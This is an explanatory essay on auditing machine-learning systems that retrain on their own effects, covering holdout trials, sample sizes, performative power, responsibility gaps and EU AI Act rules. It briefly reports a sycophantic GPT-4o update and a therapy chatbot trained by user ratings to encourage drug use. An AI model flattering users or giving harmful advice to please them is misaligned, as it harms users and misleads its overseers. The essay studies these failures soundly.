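The most direct method is to compare outcomes with those in a randomly chosen holdout group, where the model isn't used. Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider a cluster randomised trial, in which only some caregivers get access to the model, the best test of a medical model. If each doctor saw predictions for half of their patients, what they learned could influence how they treated the rest. Randomising whole clinics reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because doctors move between clinics.

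A holdout group must also stay separate for long enough. The Los Angeles patrol trial had no such separation because both methods drew on the same crime records. An auditor studying retraining should also check where the training data come from. If the bank trains its main model on everyone's records, including the holdout group's, the records unaffected by the model will weaken the feedback loop the auditor is trying to measure.

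If a system explores by randomizing its choices and logs the probability of each one, an auditor can also estimate how an earlier version would perform with current users. Suppose a platform's average visit lengthens from 9 minutes in January to 11.2 in December. In December it shows sport on a random 80% of visits, which last 12 minutes on average, and news on the other 20%, which last 8. The January version showed each half the time. To estimate how that version would perform with December's users, the auditor weights each sport visit by 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each news visit by 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The weighted average is 10 minutes. The platform's new choices therefore account for 1.2 minutes of the increase, and a change in its users accounts for the other minute.

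This calculation doesn't show why the users changed. They may have come to like the platform more because of a sports tournament, or because the platform has been showing them sport for months. Randomising individual visits reveals the immediate effect of each choice, but finding the cumulative effect requires treating the same people differently over a long period. The method also fails for any option that the system never tries.

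Adam and colleagues doubt that hospitals would accept random variation, since doctors may lose trust in a model that treats two similar patients differently. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) suggests using cases in which doctors had no access to an AI prediction or continued treatment despite a prediction of a poor outcome. These cases are worth studying, but doctors don't choose them at random. They may keep treating patients who look stronger than their records suggest, and if those patients survive, the model would seem more harmful than it is.

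An organisation that intends to give everyone the system can introduce it in stages. If twelve hospitals adopt a model in random order, one a month, the auditor can compare those that have it with those still waiting. The auditor should not use earlier adopters as the comparison for later ones, because the earlier adopters may still be drifting. The comparison ends when the twelfth hospital adopts the model, eleven months after the first, so this design would miss harm that takes two years to develop.

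Simulation can easily cover much longer periods. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that a developer with a sufficiently detailed model of how the world responds could simulate as many rounds of retraining as it liked. But a simulation contains only the causes its designer included, and the auditor doesn't know what caused the drift. An auditor can test a simulation by fitting it to the first few rounds of real data and checking whether it predicts the next few.

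Finally, an auditor can use outcomes that someone else measured. The Oakland study of drug policing used a health survey, and a lender might use a credit bureau's records to see whether people it refused repaid loans elsewhere. The outside data must measure the same outcome and be free of the model's influence. A credit bureau's records would not be free of that influence if other lenders used the same provider's model, because those lenders would probably have refused the same people.

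### How many people does a holdout group need?

A harmful effect can be large in total and still hard to detect. If a bank's model raises defaults from 5.0% to 5.5%, it causes 5,000 extra defaults per million borrowers. The number of people needed in each group to detect such a rise is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two default rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the study 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a rise of this size. With rates of 0.05 and 0.055, the squared sum is about 7.85, the term in square brackets is 0.0995 and the squared difference is 0.000025, so n is about 31,000.

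| Default rate without the model | Default rate with the model | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0% | 6.0% | 8,200 |
| 5.0% | 5.5% | 31,000 |
| 5.0% | 5.25% | 122,000 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many people. A bank with 10,000 borrowers in each group would have about a 35% chance of detecting a rise to 5.5%, so a report of "no significant difference" would be very weak evidence of safety. Small lenders that use the same provider's model could pool their results.

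These figures apply when the bank randomises individual borrowers. If it randomises branches, borrowers at the same branch may share a local employer and default together, so each one adds less information. With 1,000 borrowers per branch, even a correlation of 0.001 between them doubles the number needed, to about 62,000 in each group. Detecting drift also takes more people than detecting a fixed effect. To show that the gap between the groups had widened by half a point between two dates, an auditor would need about 62,000 people in each group at both dates, even without clustering, because both gaps contain sampling error.

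The groups don't have to be the same size. A bank with 167,000 borrowers could detect the rise to 5.5% with a holdout group of about 17,000, or a tenth of the total. Even with a practically unlimited number of other borrowers, it would need about 15,000 in the holdout group.

### How far can a system move people?

An auditor who arrives after release may have no holdout group to study. It can still be useful to ask whether the system is capable of causing a change as large as the one that occurred. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define a firm's performative power as

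P = max over f of the average, across people u, of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))].

Here z(u) is a person's current data, z_f(u) is what those data would be if the firm took action f, and "dist" is a chosen measure of the distance between them. The auditor considers every action available to the firm, works out how much each would change people's data on average, and takes the largest result. (The paper uses a supremum, which allows for cases with no exact maximum.) In the earlier example of a video platform whose users watch 10 + 0.5θ minutes a day, raising the prediction θ from 20 to 30 would raise average watching from 20 minutes to 25, so the platform's performative power over watching time is at least 5 minutes.

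Any single action gives a lower bound of this kind, so an auditor doesn't need to know how the firm makes money or who its competitors are. Hardt and colleagues used an existing estimate from search advertising that moving an advert from the second position to the first added 0.0048 clicks per showing to an average of about 0.023, an increase of 21%. To treat this as a measure of the firm's power over all its users, they had to assume that the adverts one person sees don't affect what another person clicks.

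Because the measurement is a lower bound, a large result shows that a platform could have caused a given change, but a small one doesn't rule this out. Another action might have a greater effect, or small effects might accumulate over many rounds of retraining. Hardt and colleagues also stress that power is different from harm. A map service that can redirect half a city's drivers is powerful even if it only shortens their journeys.

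The theory of performative power gives auditors some guidance on where to look first. A monopoly that can tailor its decisions to each person has the most performative power, and that power falls when people have alternatives. In one version of the model, two firms with interchangeable services have none. This suggests that auditors should scrutinize a dominant search engine or a credit score used by every lender more closely than one of many similar music apps.

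In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured performative power in online search without relying on the search company to run the experiment. Volunteers installed a browser extension that randomly rearranged their search results in the background to imitate an update to the search algorithm. The researchers analysed tens of thousands of clicks to see how different arrangements affected which results people chose. Their case study was the European Commission's antitrust investigation into Google's comparison shopping service, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Soziale Grundlagen der Informatik* page.

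An outside auditor could use the same approach on other websites that rank things. But like the Facebook feed experiments, it would miss any response from content producers, and the company's next model would still learn almost entirely from people outside the experiment.

### Auditing a system that keeps changing

Even a good experiment describes only the versions that were running at the time. Cursor can release a new version of its coding model every five hours. Ajarra and Basu (2026) note in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* that a comprehensive audit can take several months. If an audit took three months, Cursor could have replaced the audited model more than 400 times by the end.

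Audits of slower-changing models also go out of date. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) asked language models from five providers whether to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university, and repeated the test over 13 months. A year after four of the models were tested in September 2025, the providers had retired two of them, and a third was no longer available through the same route. The fourth still had the same name, but its preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk by about a fifth. The successors to the retired models had a similar preference that differed in size and form.

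Facchini recommends recording which model version produced each response and running a new audit whenever the model changes. These results concern changes made by providers, and there is no evidence that a feedback loop caused those changes. But the results do show that an organisation can keep using the same model name, change nothing itself and still rely on an outdated audit.

Checking every new version automatically would help, but repeated tests create false alarms. If 1,750 versions a year each had a 5% chance of wrongly failing, about 88 would do so. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) describes how to decide whether each update is worse than the version before it while keeping a single limit on errors across the whole series. Each decision produces a compact record that a third party can use to check the calculation.

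If each version is allowed to be 0.1 percentage points less accurate than the last, fifty versions could lose five points. At the pace Cursor releases versions, that would take less than eleven days. An auditor should therefore compare each new version with a fixed reference version as well as with the one before it. The test cases also need outcomes the system has not influenced. Otherwise, a version may pass because earlier versions changed the outcomes it is tested against.

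In another approach, by Ajarra and Basu, the owner tells the auditor what kinds of model it may switch to, and the auditor identifies which of those would preserve a property such as statistical parity, the gap between two groups' approval rates. An earlier method required the owner to keep the model's answers fixed on the auditor's test cases, which in effect prevented meaningful updates. The new approach allows much more freedom, but its guarantee applies only to a particular population. Suppose a bank approves applicants with credit scores above a cut-off, and 60% of one group and 50% of another qualify. If the bank's lending later lowers the second group's scores so that only 45% qualify, the gap grows from 10 points to 15 even though the model hasn't changed.

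Auditors can instead examine the process that produces the versions. *Rethinking Certification for Trustworthy Machine Learning-Based Applications* (2023) argues that certification should guide how a model develops as well as follow its changes. For a system that learns from its own effects, such an audit would need to cover at least five things.

| Part of the process | What the auditor would check |
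|---|---|
| Data admitted | Which records enter training, which the system influenced, and which the developer discards |
| Reward | What earns a higher score, who can change it, and whether people can be harmed while the score rises |
| Triggers | What starts a retraining, who approves the result, and whether people have had time to react to the last version |
| Limits on change | How far a new version may differ from its predecessor and from a fixed reference |
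| Rollback | Whether the developer can restore an earlier version, and how quickly |

OpenAI took about a day to restore the previous version of GPT-4o, but a rollback doesn't undo a model's effects on people or records. If users have started following new accounts, or a hospital's files contain deaths that an alert helped cause, the restored model will be working with altered data and may learn from it when it next retrains. A developer therefore has to label each record with the model version that influenced it, so that the developer can later remove the affected records.

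Process audits can easily become paperwork. *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which proposes a catalogue of audit checks, says that checking that a process exists is often more constructive than verifying that it is correct. But OpenAI already had a release process when it approved the flattering version of GPT-4o. A more demanding auditor could run a copy of the retraining system on simulated data that contain a known feedback loop, then see whether the developer's controls stop the loop.

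*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert et al., 2022) proposes a form of documentation for this purpose. A Reward Report sets out what a system is optimising, why its designers chose that objective, what they assume about its effects, and how they will evaluate it. The designers update the report after deployment and log each change. An auditor could then compare what the designers expected in January with what happened by June, which is difficult if the only record is the current code. But the developer writes the report, so the auditor would have to check it against the system's logs.

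An auditor may have good reason not to trust the developer's account. *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction* (Sanguino Bautiste, Kehrenberg and colleagues, 2026) studies institutions that show people one model and use another. For example, a bank might publish a simple credit calculator but make its real decisions with a secret model. People respond to the calculator, and the bank trains the secret model on their responses.

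The earlier example of a course whose predictions influence who passes shows what an institution could gain by publishing one model and secretly using another. Without predictions, 60% of one group and 40% of the other would pass. The best model that the course can both publish and use has an average squared error of about 0.233. If the course instead publishes predictions of 100% and 0%, the actual rates become 70% and 30%, and a secret model that predicts those rates has an error of 0.21. The course has improved its accuracy by misleading its students, which causes more of the weaker group to fail.

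An institution could disclose one model and use another to make decisions, and an auditor who examined only the disclosed model would then be studying the wrong one. Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues show that an institution's fear of losing users or its reputation would limit this behaviour, but not enough to protect people. To guard against it, the auditor could pick real decisions at random, run the same cases through the disclosed model and check that the answers match.

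### Is it fair to withhold a useful system?

People in a holdout group may miss out on something that helps them. Suppose a hospital network treats 100,000 patients a year, 10% of whom die under existing care, and introduces a model that might lower or raise that rate by one percentage point. If the network could randomise patients individually, a holdout group of 8,000 would give it about an 80% chance of detecting the harmful effect within a year. If the model works, about 80 people in the holdout group will die whom it would have saved. A harmful model that nobody notices will cause about 1,000 deaths a year.

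A one-year holdout saves lives on average if the chance of harm is above about 8%, assuming the hospital would otherwise use a harmful model for just one more year before finding out. That is a fairly low threshold for a model that nobody has tested in practice. But the calculation totals deaths without regard to who bears the risk, and a patient in the holdout group could reasonably object to going without a system that is probably useful so that other people can benefit.

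The objection is weaker when nobody knows whether the system helps, because the holdout group is not giving up a known benefit and still receives the care that everyone received before. It becomes stronger as evidence of a benefit accumulates, so the organisers should decide in advance what result would end the trial. They should also choose the holdout group at random. Otherwise, a hospital might fill it with the clinics that have the least influence, which would be unfair and would bias the comparison.

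Retraining complicates the usual rule that a trial should stop once a treatment has been shown to work. Evidence that the January version of a model saves lives is only limited evidence about the version running two years later. The developer could freeze the January version, which would remove much of the need for a continuing holdout group. If it wants to keep retraining, it has a reason to keep a small holdout group, perhaps giving those patients the January version instead of no model. They would lose only the benefit of later updates, and the hospital could measure whether the updates were helping.

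The right balance depends on what people stand to lose. A news platform can leave some users with a chronological feed for years with little harm to them, so it would need a good reason not to keep a holdout group. A police force has a harder choice, because residents of a holdout district can't decline to take part and, if the forecasts work, may suffer more crime without them. A clinic can ask for consent more easily, though patients who agree may differ from those who refuse. Rotating people in and out of the group would spread the burden more fairly, but each new member would already have spent months under the system's influence, so the group would gradually stop showing what happens without it.

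## Who is to blame when no one chose the harm?

An audit that traces a harm to a model's retraining establishes only the cause. Suppose an audit finds that a bank's monthly model updates raised defaults among its borrowers by half a percentage point. The bank is causally responsible for the rise, because those defaults would not have happened without the updates. It may or may not also deserve blame, or owe its borrowers an explanation or compensation.

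Blame usually requires control and knowledge. *It Is Not About AI, It's About Humans* describes control as the power to influence an outcome, and knowledge as what a person knew or could reasonably be expected to know about it. A bank's staff could therefore deserve blame for defaults they never predicted, if a competent lender would have checked for that risk.

Answerability is the duty to explain. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, applies the term when others can reasonably ask people to justify what they did, which takes more than reporting what caused the outcome. The duty to repair is separate. Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, calls it moral liability for damages, meaning a moral duty to compensate the victim whatever the law requires. He suggests it might be fair to make people pay for damage even when they don't deserve blame for it.

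### The lift that learned

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that learning machines cause harms for which nobody can fairly be blamed. He starts from the principle that people are responsible for a consequence only if they know the relevant facts and can choose between alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the operator can learn from the manual what the machine will do, so the operator is responsible if it works as described, and the manufacturer if it doesn't.

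Matthias next argues that learning machines upset this arrangement. Their rules change during use, in response to people and events that the manufacturer can't predict. They learn partly by trial and error, so the designer can't remove every mistake in advance. Human supervision is often impossible too, because the machine works too fast, uses information the operator lacks, or operates where no expert is available. He adds that society won't give these machines up, since simpler ones can't do the same work. He concludes that society must find some way to deal with harms when no one had enough control to be responsible for them.

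One of Matthias's examples is a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. The executive misses a meeting, causing a large financial loss. The lift had changed its own settings, so the manufacturer could neither predict nor prevent that particular wait. In a footnote, Matthias allows that the manufacturer might still be responsible for selling such lifts without properly advertising the dangers. In another, he argues that knowing that 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance wouldn't help in assigning responsibility to the manufacturer, because it doesn't guarantee against errors.

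That dismissal is much less convincing for self-caused drift, where the harm is often a change in a rate. A bank with good reason to expect that its updates will raise the default rate by half a percentage point can foresee the harm, even if it can't name the borrowers. Likewise, a drug company that knows its medicine will injure one patient in a thousand isn't excused because it can't tell which patient that will be.

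### A decision at every retraining

The bank has much more control than Matthias assumes in his argument. His lift adjusts itself without anyone's involvement, but the bank retrains in batches. Someone gathers the records, starts the training, approves the result and releases it, and could do any of these things differently. The bank updates the model twelve times a year, and each time it has a chance to examine what the previous version did.

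Automation gives people less control over any single update. Nobody at Cursor could deliberate over every version when a new one can appear every five hours. But people at the company chose that pace, the tests a new version must pass and the events that would stop a release. They control the process even when they don't inspect the result, and a company that chooses to release updates too often to review them can hardly use lack of time as an excuse.

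It is also hard to claim that nobody could have known. Google's engineers had warned of feedback loops by 2015, and by 2017 other researchers had published a simulation of one in policing and a way to correct the records. An owner that has kept its old models can sometimes estimate how strong its own feedback loop is.

A lender that has read general warnings about feedback loops doesn't yet know that its own model has a dangerous one, but it has a reason to look. Its ignorance is a fair excuse if it looks carefully and finds nothing, but its own fault if it never looks. A company can also lose this excuse later, as Facebook did once its own researchers had reported how political parties were responding to its new ranking.

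### Four gaps and many hands

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that Matthias described only one of four gaps, and that a machine's ability to learn is only one of the causes. The table lists the four gaps, with an example of how a retraining loop could produce each.

| Gap | What is missing | Example in a retraining loop |
|---|---|---|
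| Culpability | Anyone who deserves blame | Each update does little harm, and everyone involved has a reasonable excuse |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their actions to one another | A loan officer can't tell an applicant why the bank now refuses what it accepted in January |
| Public accountability | Officials who can explain their actions to the public | A private contractor decides how patrol software retrains, and the police chief can't explain the result |
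| Active responsibility | People who recognise their duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to act on it | Engineers work on accuracy and regard the model's effect on later data as someone else's job |

The gap in active responsibility deserves the most attention here because it arises before any harm occurs. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish people who don't recognise a duty from people who recognise it but lack the skill or motivation to fulfil it. OpenAI was closer to the second group when it released the GPT-4o update without testing for sycophancy, a risk its staff had discussed.

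Culpability gaps are older than AI. Large organisations have long caused harms to which many people each contributed a little and for which no individual seems to deserve the blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Dennis Thompson's 1980 work on this "problem of many hands", and Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) recounts three other barriers to accountability that she named: developers who treat bugs as inevitable, people who blame the computer, and a software industry that owns its products while denying liability for them. Drift gives developers a new version of the excuse about bugs, because they can say that the code was correct and the data changed.

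Slow harm makes the problem of many hands worse. The person who chose the proxy may have left before anyone notices the damage. The person who approved the latest update inherited data from dozens of earlier ones, and in a feedback loop the model itself contributed some of that data. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that when several agencies exchange and add to the same data, a citizen may not know whom to approach about an error that came from many minor contributions.

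### Does carelessness fill the gap?

Königs accepts that responsibility gaps may exist but thinks their defenders have not explained when they occur. He imagines an engineer who deploys an autonomous vehicle she can neither control nor predict, without trying to reduce the risks. When it injures bystanders, she is plainly to blame, and the vehicle's unpredictability doesn't excuse her. A true gap would therefore exist only if everyone took proper care and the machine's autonomy were the reason nobody was responsible.

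Drift comes close to creating a responsibility gap. Suppose a bank corrects its records, keeps 10,000 borrowers under its old model as a holdout group, and compares them with 10,000 others. By the earlier calculation, it has only about a 35% chance of detecting a rise in defaults from 5.0% to 5.5%. If it misses the rise, about 50 extra people in every 10,000 will default, and the bank may deserve no blame, unless it could easily have pooled its results with other lenders. Strictly, this isn't a gap by Königs's definition, because the bank's excuse is the limits of sampling, not the model's autonomy. Königs also sets aside the problem of many hands.

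Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that people who can escape blame will take less care. Königs replies that careless people remain blameworthy, so they still have a reason to be careful. He is right that they would deserve blame, but blame deters people only if someone can discover their carelessness. When a harm appears only in aggregate, a bank that keeps no holdout group and deletes its old models is the least likely to be caught. Failing to keep that evidence should therefore count as carelessness, whether or not anyone can later prove the harm.

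Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, rejects the idea of a responsibility gap. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, summarises his reasoning as a dilemma. If we can trace the harm to a person, that person is responsible and there is no gap. If we can't, nobody is a fitting target for blame, so demanding blame is misplaced and there is still no gap.

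When a deployed model retrains on its own effects, harm can build up over many updates without anyone choosing it. If one official had ordered the same harm in a single day, people would rightly have blamed that official. When the harm results from fifty updates instead, those affected may be wrong to insist on a culprit, but it is just as reasonable for them to demand an explanation and repair.

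*Find the Gap* agrees with Tigard that gaps in knowledge and control are routine in human life and don't by themselves remove responsibility. But it objects that he doesn't explain what justifies holding people responsible despite those gaps. It suggests that holding people responsible helps them become more responsible. This justification suits retraining unusually well, because the people who approved last month's update will usually approve the next one too.

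### Answering without fault

Kiener starts with a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver doesn't deserve blame, but it would be callous of him to call the death bad luck and drive on. Kiener argues that the driver owes the parents an answer, even if he can only say that he took every care and failed. In general, people are answerable for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had a duty to guard against that kind of harm.

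A small contribution to a harm is enough to make someone answerable for it, and one person's answerability doesn't reduce anyone else's. Kiener therefore sees an abundance of responsibility in AI where others see a gap. This abundance is also a problem, because holding everyone answerable is impractical and picking out a few people is arbitrary.

One way around this is for someone to take responsibility voluntarily. *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* asks whether suitable people can take responsibility for harm caused by a machine simply by saying so. Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a person of high standing accept responsibility in advance for whatever a military robot does, as a condition of holding a prestigious office.

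Accepting responsibility in advance helps with slow harms. If the responsibility belongs to an office, it outlasts the people who leave, so the public knows whom to ask two years later. But a person who signs at launch accepts responsibility for a system that will have changed many times by then. They should renew the commitment at every major retraining and have the power to stop the next one. Without that power, they would be taking the blame for other people's decisions. Danaher describes a similar danger in self-driving cars, where the human user takes the blame for a system that others designed and control. Madeleine Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone".

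Answerability is especially useful while a loop is still running. *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem* notes that expressing a grievance can prompt an apology and a change in future behaviour. Nothing the lorry driver says can bring back the child. A bank called to answer for its model can still change the next update, though that doesn't compensate borrowers who have already defaulted.

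### When a gap might be welcome

Danaher argues that we should sometimes want a responsibility gap. Some choices are tragic because every option sacrifices something morally important, as when a hospital has to divide too little money between treatments. People who make such choices suffer for them, and others often blame them unfairly whatever they decide. A machine can make these choices without distress, but Danaher thinks this helps only if we stop looking for someone to blame afterwards.

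He limits the argument to choices that really are tragic and to systems that inspire confidence in their reliability and in how they handle the trade-offs. He also wants open discussion before anyone delegates the choice, partly to prevent what other writers call agency laundering, in which people use a machine to hide their own responsibility.

Dividing too few officers between neighbourhoods could well be a tragic choice, but it is hard to keep a retraining system within Danaher's limits. A city might openly debate and approve how the January version divides patrols, then find by December that the software divides them in a way nobody debated. His argument therefore supports delegating to a fixed version much better than to later versions that nobody has seen yet.

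For unexpected harms, he suggests a social insurance fund that pays without finding anyone liable. This is more promising for drift, because the fund could compensate a whole group when nobody can tell which members the system harmed. But if taxpayers alone financed it, organisations would have less reason to prevent the harm, so it would make sense to charge those that choose to keep retraining.

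### A vendor, a police force and a city

No real predictive policing programme ended with a finding of fault for a feedback loop, so the example here is invented. A vendor writes patrol software, a police force supplies the records, and a city pays for a yearly contract. The software assigns 1,000 drug patrols a month to two districts, starting with 500 in each. A patrol has a 10% chance of finding an offence in Northside and an 11% chance in Southside. If patrols should be proportional to crime, Southside should get 52.4% of them. Each month, the software divides the patrols in proportion to the offences officers found in each district the month before.

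| Month | Southside's share of patrols | Offences recorded there, compared with the right split |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 3 fewer |
| 2 | 52.4% | The same |
| 12 | 74.0% | 24 more |
| 13 | 75.8% | 26 more |
| 24 | 90.0% | 41 more |

The first retraining improves the split of patrols, and no later one moves more than 24 patrols in 1,000, so an official who compared each map only with the last would never see an alarming change. In month 24, officers record about 99 offences in Southside, 41 more than they would under the right split, but no resident can show that their own arrest was one of the 41. The people arrested did commit offences, but they could complain that equally guilty people in Northside are now far less likely to be arrested. Law-abiding residents of Northside could also complain that they have lost most of their patrols.

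Suppose that in the tenth month local researchers publish an analysis of the loop and residents take it to the city council. The city renews the contract two months later without asking for the patrol logs. The loop adds about 134 recorded offences in Southside in the first year and 413 in the second, so three quarters of the excess comes after the renewal.

There are at least three ways to divide responsibility for this, and they give different answers.

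| | Control over retraining | Access to evidence | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Wrote the update rule, and can correct it or stop it | Sees the crime records but not where officers went | Receives the fee |
| Police force | Chooses what to record and whether to follow the map | Holds both the crime records and the patrol logs | Spends less time planning, and can cite the forecast to defend its patrols |
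| City | Can't alter an update, but can end them all at renewal | Has the researchers' warning and can demand the logs | Gets more effective policing, if the forecasts work |

Judged by control, the vendor is to blame, and judged by evidence, the police force is. Judged by benefit, the vendor is to blame if it charges a fee, but Los Angeles at one stage got PredPol free. A vendor that gave its software away would look almost innocent by this test while still controlling every update. Even when there is a flat fee, it doesn't grow as patrols become more uneven, so the vendor doesn't profit from the drift itself. Benefit is therefore a poor guide to who is to blame. It is a better guide to who should repair the harm, since those who gain from a risky system can fairly bear more of that burden.

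The vendor had control and the force had the evidence, which is more troublesome because it gives both organisations an excuse. The vendor can say that it never saw where the officers went, and the force can say that it never saw the update rule. Neither excuse is good, because the danger was public knowledge. The vendor should have refused to retrain on officers' finds without logs of where they went, and the force should have asked what the software did with its records. The vendor deserves more of the blame for the first year, because it designed the loop and could have used a published correction.

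The city contributed least to the first year's harm, but it could have prevented all of the harm in the second year. Only the city could have used the contract to make the vendor disclose its update rule and the force share its logs. Once it renewed the contract after being warned, it shared the blame for the harm that followed. *From liability gaps to liability overlaps* similarly argues that responsibility can come from any influence over the events that led to a harm.

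On Kiener's view, all three organisations owe the residents an answer, even for the first year. His problem of abundance looks manageable here because three organisations are not too many to question, but finding the individuals responsible inside each one could be much harder. If the force had instead run the retraining itself on licensed software, it would have had most of the control. The vendor would then have owed the force at least a clear warning about the loop. Even Matthias might expect a similar warning from the lift manufacturer.

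### What the people who supply the data owe

The force both uses the software and supplies its data. In CHANCE's *Who is Accountable for Data Bias?*, the data scientist Charna Parkey argues that when a product learns from its own use, users should tell whoever collects the data if they are using the product incorrectly or if their data will skew the next training set. She adds that an organisation that buys a biased hiring product must measure the bias and correct for it. This is a reasonable demand on a police force, which has staff, logs and a contract. By her standard, the force should have told the vendor that its officers had found the recorded offences while on patrols the software had planned.

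It is much less reasonable to demand this of someone who clicks on a video. A single click has almost no effect on the next model, and the person clicking neither controls the retraining nor has any evidence of where it is leading. Kiener holds that everyone involved in using AI shares a duty to guard against its usual risks, but a duty can't achieve much if people have no means of fulfilling it. Residents who report burglaries owe the police only an honest report.

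Responsibility depends partly on knowledge and intent. The political parties that posted more attacks because Facebook's ranking rewarded them understood the loop and used it, so they share responsibility for what the ranking went on to promote. The simulated users who praised a therapy chatbot for encouraging them to take drugs are the opposite case. Their ratings trained the harmful behaviour, but they were also its victims. Blaming them would excuse the developer who decided to treat their approval as a measure of good advice. That developer should at least tell users that their reactions will train the next model, because people can't be careful with feedback they don't know they are giving.

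## What do regulators require of systems that keep learning?

In the invented patrol example, the vendor and the police force could each have looked for the feedback loop, but neither had a legal duty to do so. The EU's AI Act creates such a duty for the providers of some systems. It also has rules, adapted from product safety law, about changes after release. Those rules are harder to apply to a feedback loop because most products change only when somebody changes them.

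### The rule on feedback loops

Apart from its bans, the Act's strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems. Some of these are parts of products that EU safety law covers, such as medical devices. Others stand alone and serve a purpose listed in the Act's Annex III, such as screening job applicants. Before releasing a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements.

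Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act applies to high-risk systems that "continue to learn" after release. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, providers must design these systems to remove the risk that "possibly biased outputs" will affect later inputs or, if they can't, to minimize it. They must also take appropriate measures against any feedback loops that remain.

This wording suits a lender whose model wrongly refuses a whole group. It is less suited to self-fulfilling predictions, such as those of the hospital model that predicts deaths, because the model's provider could point to records that match the predictions and argue that the outputs were never biased.

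The Act doesn't specify how much a provider must do. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, point out that Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of robustness in one paragraph and requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" in another. They think the stricter phrase clarifies what "appropriate" means, though the Act also allows some risk to remain. The Commission asked European standards bodies to supply the technical detail by April 2025, but the standards are late.

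Article 15 also requires consistent performance throughout a system's lifecycle. Nolte and colleagues note that the Act doesn't define consistency, and that researchers often measure it by how much a metric varies over time. That could be a poor test for a feedback loop, since in the intensive-care simulation described earlier, a standard accuracy measure stayed steady over about 50 updates while the false alarm rate kept rising.

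### Does monthly retraining count as continuing to learn?

Nolte and colleagues read the rule on feedback loops as covering online learning, in which a model keeps updating as new data arrive. They contrast this with offline models, which developers train once on a fixed data set. An offline model can still change the world it makes predictions about, and they argue that its provider may have to address that effect under Article 15's general accuracy requirement.

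A bank that retrains its model every month fits neither description. Each version stays the same while it is in use, but the bank's lending keeps changing in response to its own earlier decisions.

The more convincing reading of Article 15(4) includes the bank, because the article doesn't mention online learning or set a minimum speed. Cursor retrains its coding model in batches and can release a new version every five hours. If batches didn't count, a company could avoid the rule by storing each day's data and retraining in the evening. The argument for excluding the bank relies on Recital 128, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, which describes continued learning as a system automatically adapting how it performs its functions. If staff approve every new version, the adaptation isn't fully automatic. No court has ruled on the question, because Article 15 doesn't apply until December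 2027.

Even on the narrower reading, the bank would have some duties. Regardless of how the model learns, Article 10 requires providers that train high-risk systems on data to examine the data for harmful bias, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs.

A 2026 amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, makes these checks easier. Providers could already use sensitive data, such as people's ethnicity, to look for bias in high-risk systems when strictly necessary. Deployers may now do so too, but the amendment doesn't require them to. Whoever uses the data must delete them once the bias is gone, if not before. The deletion rule works well for a single error but less well for a loop, because retraining may bring the bias back after the bank has deleted the data it would need to notice.

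### When does an update create a new system?

Under Article 3(23) of the EU AI Act, a substantial modification is a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan for in the initial conformity assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters its intended purpose. The law treats the modified system as new, so it needs a new conformity assessment. For systems that continue to learn, Article 43(4) provides that changes don't count as substantial if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation.

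The think tank CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) tests these rules on a hypothetical retailer that buys a tool to rank applicants for entry-level jobs.

| Change to the hiring tool | Who makes it | Is it a substantial modification? |
|---|---|---|
| Assesses existing staff for promotion using new kinds of data, and analyses applicants' videos | Retailer | Probably, unless the initial assessment covered it |
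| Ranks applicants for every job at the company | Retailer | Unclear, because the tool does the same work but affects more people |
| Retrains on the latest twelve months of applications | Retailer | Unclear, because accuracy may shift between demographic groups |
| Uses different scoring weights and a lower cut-off | Retailer | Unclear, because the risks may change although the code and training data don't |
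| Runs on a newer general-purpose model | Vendor | Depends on whether the initial assessment anticipated it |

CERRE describes the retraining as routine because the new data are of the same kind as the old. With a feedback loop, the new data match the old only in format. Suppose the retailer starts using the tool in January. If the retailer retrains it in April, the tool will have screened a quarter of the past year's applications. By the following January it will have screened all of them, and the retailer will know how applicants perform on the job only if they passed the screening. The retailer follows the same procedure both times, but the second retraining is much more likely to reinforce the tool's mistakes.

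Legally, retraining is a substantial modification if it affects compliance in a way the initial assessment did not allow for, such as by making the tool much less accurate for older applicants. CERRE proposes that official guidance base the test on whether performance or bias has changed significantly, perhaps with numerical thresholds.

Small changes can add up to a substantial one even if none is substantial alone. In the invented patrol example, no retraining moved more than 24 patrols in 1,000, yet one district's share rose from 50% to 90% in two years. CERRE suggests that the Commission's AI Office consider periodic reviews of whether a series of minor updates amounts to a substantial modification. These reviews would address cumulative change, but CERRE warns that they would also add to companies' compliance work.

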